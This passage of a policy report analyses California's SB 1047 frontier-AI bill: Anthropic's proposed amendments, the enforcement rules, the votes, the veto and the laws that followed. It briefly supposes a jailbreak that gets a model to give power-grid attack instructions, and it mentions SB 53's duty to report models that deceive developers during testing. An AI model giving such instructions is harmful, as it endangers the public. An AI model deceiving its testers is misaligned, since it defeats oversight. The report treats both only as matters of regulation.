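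Wiener responded to the argument that developers could leave California by saying that the bill would apply to any developer doing business in the state, wherever it was based. Andreessen Horowitz correctly objected that the text contained no such condition, since its definition of a developer did not mention California. The firm then argued both that the bill unconstitutionally burdened commerce between states and that developers could escape it by moving away. Those claims are hard to reconcile, because a law that companies can avoid by leaving the state is less of a burden on business elsewhere.

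OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill on August 21, also arguing that regulation should be federal. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote that weapons risks were a national security matter, that federal agencies had the expertise to deal with them, and that competing state laws would spread scarce experts too thinly. He also warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California. Wiener responded that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This was nearly true, since Kwon mentioned the protocols, the Attorney General and the Board of Frontier Models only to argue that the federal government should do such work.

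Congress had passed nothing comparable, which weakened the federal argument. Kwon named three bills that OpenAI supported. He said they would back a federal AI safety institute, widen access to research computing and train workers, but he mentioned no safety duties for developers in any of them. In *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply to the House Democrats from the co-sponsor Encode Justice, Gandhi noted that Congress could override California's law whenever it passed its own.

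### Anthropic's proposal

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, agreed with Wiener that a law was needed. In a July 23 letter to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) wrote that models would probably be capable of catastrophic harm in the near future and that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage the risk. However, its position on the bill was "support if amended".

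Anthropic's main objection came from experience with its own safety protocol, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Its leaders, including the chief executive, had spent months refining the policy, but the company found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product launch. If Anthropic could not foresee how its own policy would work, the company argued, a state agency with no experience of building frontier models was likely to require the wrong things. It also argued that developers could not specify every test in advance, because training could last several months, and that companies needed room to experiment until good practice emerged.

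Anthropic proposed requiring every developer of a model costing over $100 million to publish a safety protocol, but letting the company decide what it contained. The state could punish a company that failed to publish a protocol or lied about following it. If a protocol that fell short of best practice materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if the catastrophe was an attack by someone else.

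This directly rejected Y Combinator's principle. Anthropic agreed that a court should not blame a laptop maker when a terrorist uses one of its laptops to plan an attack, since the maker cannot realistically prevent it. But a developer can train an AI model to refuse to help. In Anthropic's view, developers therefore have a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it.

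The letter translated the proposal into amendments, including these:

| Subject | July 3 text | Anthropic's request |
|---|---|---|
| State oversight | Frontier Model Division | No division; the Government Operations Agency could raise the thresholds to cover fewer models |
| Enforcement before harm | Penalties for breaking any duty | Only for failing to write, publish or follow a protocol, for false statements about it, or for imminent catastrophic risks |
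| Prices | Uniform public prices for models and computing | Remove |
| Cloud customers | Identity and purpose checks | Remove, as a duplicate of federal requirements |
| Whistleblowers | Protected employees and contractors who reported a dangerous model, even if the company had broken no law | Protect employees who report false statements or breaches of the protocol |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days |
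| Certification | Under penalty of perjury | No mention of perjury or criminal penalties |
| Deleting a model | A court could order it after harm or an imminent threat | Keep a minimal number of highly secure copies |

Anthropic thought that a 72-hour reporting deadline would distract the people dealing with an incident, and that the rules on contractors could reach a company's food suppliers. It also wanted to exclude authorized military and intelligence operations from the definition of critical harm. It promised to support the bill only if the Legislature accepted all its amendments, and said it "may or may not" support the bill if the Legislature accepted some of them.

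Anthropic wrote that the state should not enforce what was in a protocol, but its proposal would have let the state sue a company for failing to implement one. The state could then sue a company for breaking a strict promise but not for making a weak one, which would encourage vague protocols. Anthropic relied on liability after a catastrophe to correct this, because a court would then compare the company's protocol with best practice. The July text's jury instructions already leaned toward such a comparison.

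### One attack under both versions

Suppose a company spends $200 million on computing to train a model and sells access to it online. The model refuses requests for help with hacking, but the company never tests a well-known trick for getting around these refusals, though its competitors do. A criminal group uses the trick to get precise instructions, unavailable elsewhere, for attacking a power grid. The attack causes $2 billion of damage.

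Under the July text, if anyone had noticed the missing test before the attack, the Attorney General could have sued then and sought a penalty of up to $20 million for a first violation. The main question would have been whether the company's tests and safeguards were reasonable. After the attack, the Attorney General could also have asked for damages and for an order to modify or shut down the model. The company could not have avoided liability by making its customers responsible in its terms of service, because the bill voided such clauses. Victims could still have brought ordinary negligence suits, in which the company might have argued that the criminals alone had caused the damage.

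Under Anthropic's proposal, the state could not have sued over the missing test unless the company had promised to run it, had lied about it, or had created an imminent risk of catastrophe. After the attack, however, competitors' tests would have been evidence that the company's protocol fell short of best practice, and the criminals' involvement would not have freed it from sharing liability. Its share of $2 billion could easily exceed the $20 million penalty. If its protocol had matched the best in the industry and the attack had succeeded anyway, the company would probably have had a good defense.

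### Liability that comes too late

The obvious objection to Anthropic's plan is that companies would be sued only after a catastrophe. Gandhi, like Wiener in 2023, pointed to social media as a warning against waiting. Anthropic replied that liability changes companies' behavior beforehand, because a company that expects to pay for a disaster will spend money to avoid one.

Deterrence through liability works only if the company believes in the danger and could pay for the damage. Anthropic counted it as an advantage that skeptics of catastrophic risk could decline to guard against it "at their own peril", but a catastrophe would mostly harm other people. Limited assets weaken the incentive even for a company that takes the risk seriously. For example, a developer worth $1 billion might have a model that could cause $50 billion of damage. A $5 million safeguard that lowered the chance of this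 by one in a thousand would prevent $50 million of expected damage to society. It would save the developer only $1 million, because the developer cannot lose more than it owns, so a purely self-interested company would not buy it.

Anthropic's exception for imminent catastrophic risks partly addressed the problem of timing, since it would have let the state act before anyone was hurt. But Anthropic also wanted to drop the requirement that companies file protocols and other documents with a state agency, which would have left officials with fewer ways to discover such a risk in time. The letter offered no remedy, such as compulsory insurance, for damage that exceeded what a company could pay. The July text did not require insurance either, and its penalties were small compared with the cost of a catastrophe, but the state could collect them before the model did any damage, while the company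 was still solvent.

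## The August 2024 amendments, the final enforcement rules and the votes

The Assembly Appropriations Committee put SB 1047 on its suspense file on August 7. On August 15 it approved the bill with amendments that met many of Anthropic's requests, and the new text appeared on August 19.

The Assembly amended the bill again on August 22. The official digests of the two August versions, which CalMatters reproduces in *SB 1047* (2024), describe the same duties and powers, so the second round probably made only small corrections. The enrolled bill, the final version sent to the governor, hardly differs from the August 22 text. Most of the changes shown in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) are as small as a comma or "operative" in place of "operable".

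### From reasonable assurance to reasonable care

The July text had required developers to name tests and results that would give "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk. The August text required "reasonable care" instead. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* defined this as the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. The difference matters most when a developer tests thoroughly but misses a danger nobody had foreseen. That developer has taken reasonable care, but under the July text a court might have doubted that its tests gave any real assurance. Judges also know the new standard well because it is the usual one in negligence cases.

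The ban on releasing or using a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm did not use the new wording. Under a literal reading, a developer could have broken this rule by misjudging the risk, even if it had taken every sensible precaution. A court would probably have considered how careful the developer had been when deciding whether the risk was unreasonable, but the text did not require the court to do so.

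The amendments also removed the penalty of perjury. Executives would instead send the Attorney General a "statement of compliance", and Calvin wrote that existing law on giving false documents to public agencies would apply to it. The statement had to contain the same risk estimates, so Andreessen Horowitz's objection to them was as strong as before.

Another amendment limited the harms covered to those that the developer's own model had caused or materially enabled. Calvin gave the example of a criminal who turns a safe model into a dangerous one. If the criminal could have built the dangerous model just as easily from scratch, the original developer would not be responsible.

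### What Anthropic got

The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the California Legislature's enrolled text.

| Anthropic's request | Enrolled text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division and leave the Government Operations Agency only a power to raise thresholds | No division, but the agency could move the computing thresholds either way, issue guidance and write binding rules for auditors | Partly granted |
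| Before harm, enforce only against missing or broken protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophic risks | Developers' penalties required harm or an imminent threat; injunctions were available for any violation | Partly granted |
| Make liability depend on the quality of the protocol | Quality was one of four factors in judging reasonable care | Partly granted |
| Keep secure copies of any model a court orders deleted | Deletion was no longer a named remedy, but courts could order any relief they thought appropriate | Partly granted |
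| Make developers publish their protocols | Publication with redactions | Granted |
| Let developers settle on specific tests after training starts | A testing procedure before training, with records of specific tests before release | Granted |
| Drop perjury | Statement of compliance | Granted |
| Drop uniform pricing | No pricing rule | Granted |
| Drop the checks on cloud customers | Checks kept | Refused |
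| Allow 15 days to report incidents | 72 hours | Refused |
| Protect only whistleblowers who report false statements or breaches of the protocol | Broader protection kept | Refused |
| Exclude authorized military and intelligence operations from critical harm | No exclusion, though duties gave way where they strictly conflicted with a federal contract | Refused |

The refusals mostly concerned side issues. On enforcement, which Anthropic cared about most, the Legislature in one respect limited penalties more than the company had asked. Anthropic had been willing to let the state punish a developer that published no protocol at all, but under the enrolled text that failure carried no civil penalty unless it led to harm or an imminent threat.

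### Penalties, damages and injunctions

Section 22606 of the final text allowed a civil penalty against a developer only if its violation killed or injured at least one person, caused property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

The maximum penalties stayed at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30 percent for any later one. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the limits were $10 million and $30 million. They did not vary with the amount of harm a violation caused.

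After a catastrophe, damages would have mattered much more than penalties. The Attorney General could seek monetary damages, punitive damages, legal fees and any other relief the court considered appropriate. Penalties would have gone into a state law enforcement fund, but the bill did not specify who would receive the damages. To stop companies from hiding assets, the bill would have let a court hold all the related companies responsible for the whole amount if they had deliberately and unreasonably arranged their corporate structure to avoid liability and this would prevent the state from recovering money. The state still could not have recovered the full amount from a developer whose entire group was worth less than the damage.

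By contrast, the final text dropped the July condition that an injunction required some harm or an imminent threat. Calvin described this as a return to ordinary California law, under which a court grants an injunction only against a wrongful act that threatens irreparable injury. He called that bar "high but reachable".

Under the August text, the state could no longer fine a careless developer before any harm or imminent threat, but it might now be able to make the developer test better. In the earlier example of a company that never tested a well-known trick for getting around its model's refusals, the Attorney General could have sought the $20 million penalty before an attack only if the omission already posed an imminent threat. He could have asked a court to order the test, but would have had to persuade a judge that skipping it threatened irreparable injury.

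The enrolled text does not require the state to wait for a catastrophic event before suing for an injunction. Some journalists and advocacy groups missed this. Consumer Watchdog, a consumer group, wrote that the state could now sue for an injunction only after such an event.

### How a court would judge reasonable care

The bill listed four considerations that were "relevant but not conclusive":

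- the quality of the developer's safety and security protocol
- how faithfully the developer followed it
- whether the protocol and its implementation were worse than, comparable to or better than those of developers of similarly powerful models
- how rigorously the developer investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risks of critical harm

In July, the comparison with competitors had been only a topic for model jury instructions, but now it was part of the bill's rules. It gave companies a reason to keep up with the best protocols, as Anthropic had wanted. If every developer had a poor protocol, the comparison alone would have counted in their favor, but a court could still have found them all careless because no factor was conclusive.

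### Penalties for auditors and cloud companies

Operators of computing clusters who neglected the customer checks faced penalties of up to $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for later ones and $10 million in total for related violations, even if no harm resulted. The same clause covered auditors but cited the wrong paragraph of the audit rules. It penalized them for violating paragraph (6), which required the developer to publish the audit report, rather than paragraph (7), which banned auditors from knowingly making material misrepresentations.

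The mistake would probably have done little damage, because the clause also penalized auditors who intentionally or recklessly broke any other audit rule, which would normally cover a knowing lie. A second problem is harder to fix by interpretation. The $50,000 limit applied only to a first violation of the cloud rules, so the text set no clear limit below the $10 million total for an auditor's first offense.

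### The Government Operations Agency and the board

The Government Operations Agency took over three tasks from the eliminated Frontier Model Division. By January 2027, and every year after that, it had to update the computing thresholds, issue binding rules for auditors and publish guidance on preventing critical harm. The guidance and the audit rules had to be consistent with those of NIST and the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which reduced the risk of conflicting state and federal standards. As in July, the guidance was not binding on developers.

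Under the amendments, companies would have sent their compliance statements, incident reports and protocols to the Attorney General, whose office could sue but had no particular expertise in AI. The amendments also removed the division's power to charge fees and its duty to publish summaries of what it learned. The public would have had to rely on the redacted protocols and audit reports that companies published.

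The nine-member Board of Frontier Models had to approve the agency's guidance as well as its regulations. The governor would appoint five members, the Speaker of the Assembly two academics with expertise in AI, and the Senate Rules Committee the other two. The text required members to be free of outside influence and to take instructions from no one. But those who appointed members could remove their appointees at will, so a governor who disliked a regulation could have replaced up to five of the nine people voting on it.

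### Whistleblowers

The bill barred developers and their contractors from stopping employees from going to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, or punishing them for it. An employee needed reasonable cause to believe that the developer was breaking the bill's safety rules or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The second ground applied even if the company had broken no law and the model was too small to be a covered model. The bill also protected corporate officers, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks.

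Developers also had to run an anonymous internal reporting process. Anyone who reported a problem would get monthly updates, and directors and officers not implicated in the complaint would see it at least quarterly. The August amendments let contractors' staff use the developer's process, so contractors no longer had to set up their own. The Attorney General or Labor Commissioner could publish complaints after removing confidential and dangerous details.

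An employee who suffered retaliation could ask a court for temporary relief. The state could collect a penalty for retaliation only if the conduct also violated the Labor Code. This condition limited how much the new rules added to existing law.

### Reactions to the amended bill

Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Newsom on August 21 that the new version was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". It now believed the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. Anthropic did not ask Newsom in the letter to sign the bill.

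Anthropic saw the main benefit in making developers adopt safety protocols and be honest about them. Some competitors still had no protocol, and nothing specifically prevented a company from misleading the public about its tests. Anthropic also thought that tying liability to the quality of a protocol would encourage research into reducing risk. It expected serious misuse to become possible in perhaps one to three years and doubted that Congress would act in time.

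Anthropic's largest remaining worry was that the audits might reintroduce regulation before any harm had occurred. Auditors would have to check compliance with every requirement, including the broad duty of reasonable care, under binding rules from the Government Operations Agency. Officially optional guidance might then become compulsory in practice. The concern was reasonable, though developers did not have to adopt an auditor's recommendations and faced no penalty for an unfavorable report alone. Anthropic also worried about injunctions issued before any harm. It partly blamed the bill's supporters for the opposition, saying they had paid too little attention to unnecessary burdens until late in the process.

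The amendments did not satisfy opponents who objected to a state law of this kind. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) told the Speaker that Wiener had made "great improvements", and they welcomed public reporting, whistleblower protection and CalCompute, but they still asked the Assembly to reject the bill. Wiener had promoted the bill as applying to only a few large companies. Lofgren and Eshoo argued that this might give those companies too much influence over the regulator. The conflict-of-interest rule for the board partly addressed this concern, but it did not prevent lobbying.

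Consumer Watchdog, a supporter, reported that the changes had loosened legal liability but left the framework "still intact". Senator Scott Wiener maintained that he had not conceded everything the industry wanted, according to Fortune. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton still described the bill as legislation "with real teeth" in Wiener's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, and Elon Musk endorsed it. Two former OpenAI employees wrote to Newsom that the company was opposing requirements it mostly claimed to meet already, according to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*.

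### The votes

The California Legislature's action history records these votes on whether the bill should advance:

| Date in 2024 | Body | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2 | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9 | 0 |
| April 23 | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11 | 0 |
| May 16 | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5 | 0 |
| May 21 | Full Senate | 32 | 1 |
| June 18 | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 8 | 0 |
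| July 2 | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9 | 1 |
| August 15 | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11 | 3 |
| August 28 | Full Assembly | 48 | 16 |
| August 29 | Full Senate, concurrence | 30 | 9 |

Contemporary reports gave different numbers for the last two votes. Senator Scott Wiener announced an Assembly vote of 49–15, while Bloomberg Law's *AI Public Safety Risk Legislation Sent to California Governor* (2024) gave 41–7 in the Assembly and 29–9 in the Senate. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) lists 48 names in favor and 16 against. One member switching from yes to no would explain the difference from Wiener's figure, and the Assembly let a member change a vote on another bill that day. The Bloomberg figures may be early counts.

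Opposition grew while the bill became less demanding. Only one senator voted against it in May, when it still covered cheaper models and provided for a Frontier Model Division. Nine senators voted against the August version, after technology companies, investors and members of Congress had campaigned against the bill for most of the summer. In the Assembly, seven of the 16 members who voted no were Democrats, and two Republicans voted yes.

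### The veto and the laws that followed

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He wrote in his veto message that the bill's focus on only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also criticized the bill for applying strict standards without considering whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

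Newsom's first objection conflicted with much of the bill's history, since Wiener had tried to reassure small developers by dropping the clause on models of similar performance. Restoring the clause would have partly answered Newsom, but even a capability test would not have accounted for where a company used its model.

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group to develop a framework for regulating frontier models (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). The group's June 2025 report recommended a "trust, but verify" approach. Wiener based SB 53 partly on that report, and Newsom signed the bill in September 2025.

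SB 53, in force since January 2026, kept SB 1047's requirements to publish safety protocols and report incidents, its whistleblower protections and its plan for CalCompute. Large developers must publish redacted versions of their protocols and risk evaluations and report critical incidents within 15 days, the deadline Anthropic had requested in 2024. According to Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, they must also report when a model deceives them during testing in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, which SB 1047 did not explicitly require.

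SB 53 left out the duty of reasonable care, the ban on releasing dangerous models, the shutdown requirement, compulsory audits and the checks on cloud customers. It also created no new liability for harm, which was the main alternative Anthropic had proposed to such rules. But the Attorney General can seek penalties for violations before any harm occurs, including when a large developer fails to publish or follow its protocol. In that respect SB 53 is stricter than the final SB 1047, although its duties are much lighter.

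New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that the law requires frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks. They must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, the same deadline as in SB 1047, and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audits begin in 2028, the same year audits would have begun under the July 2024 version of SB 1047.
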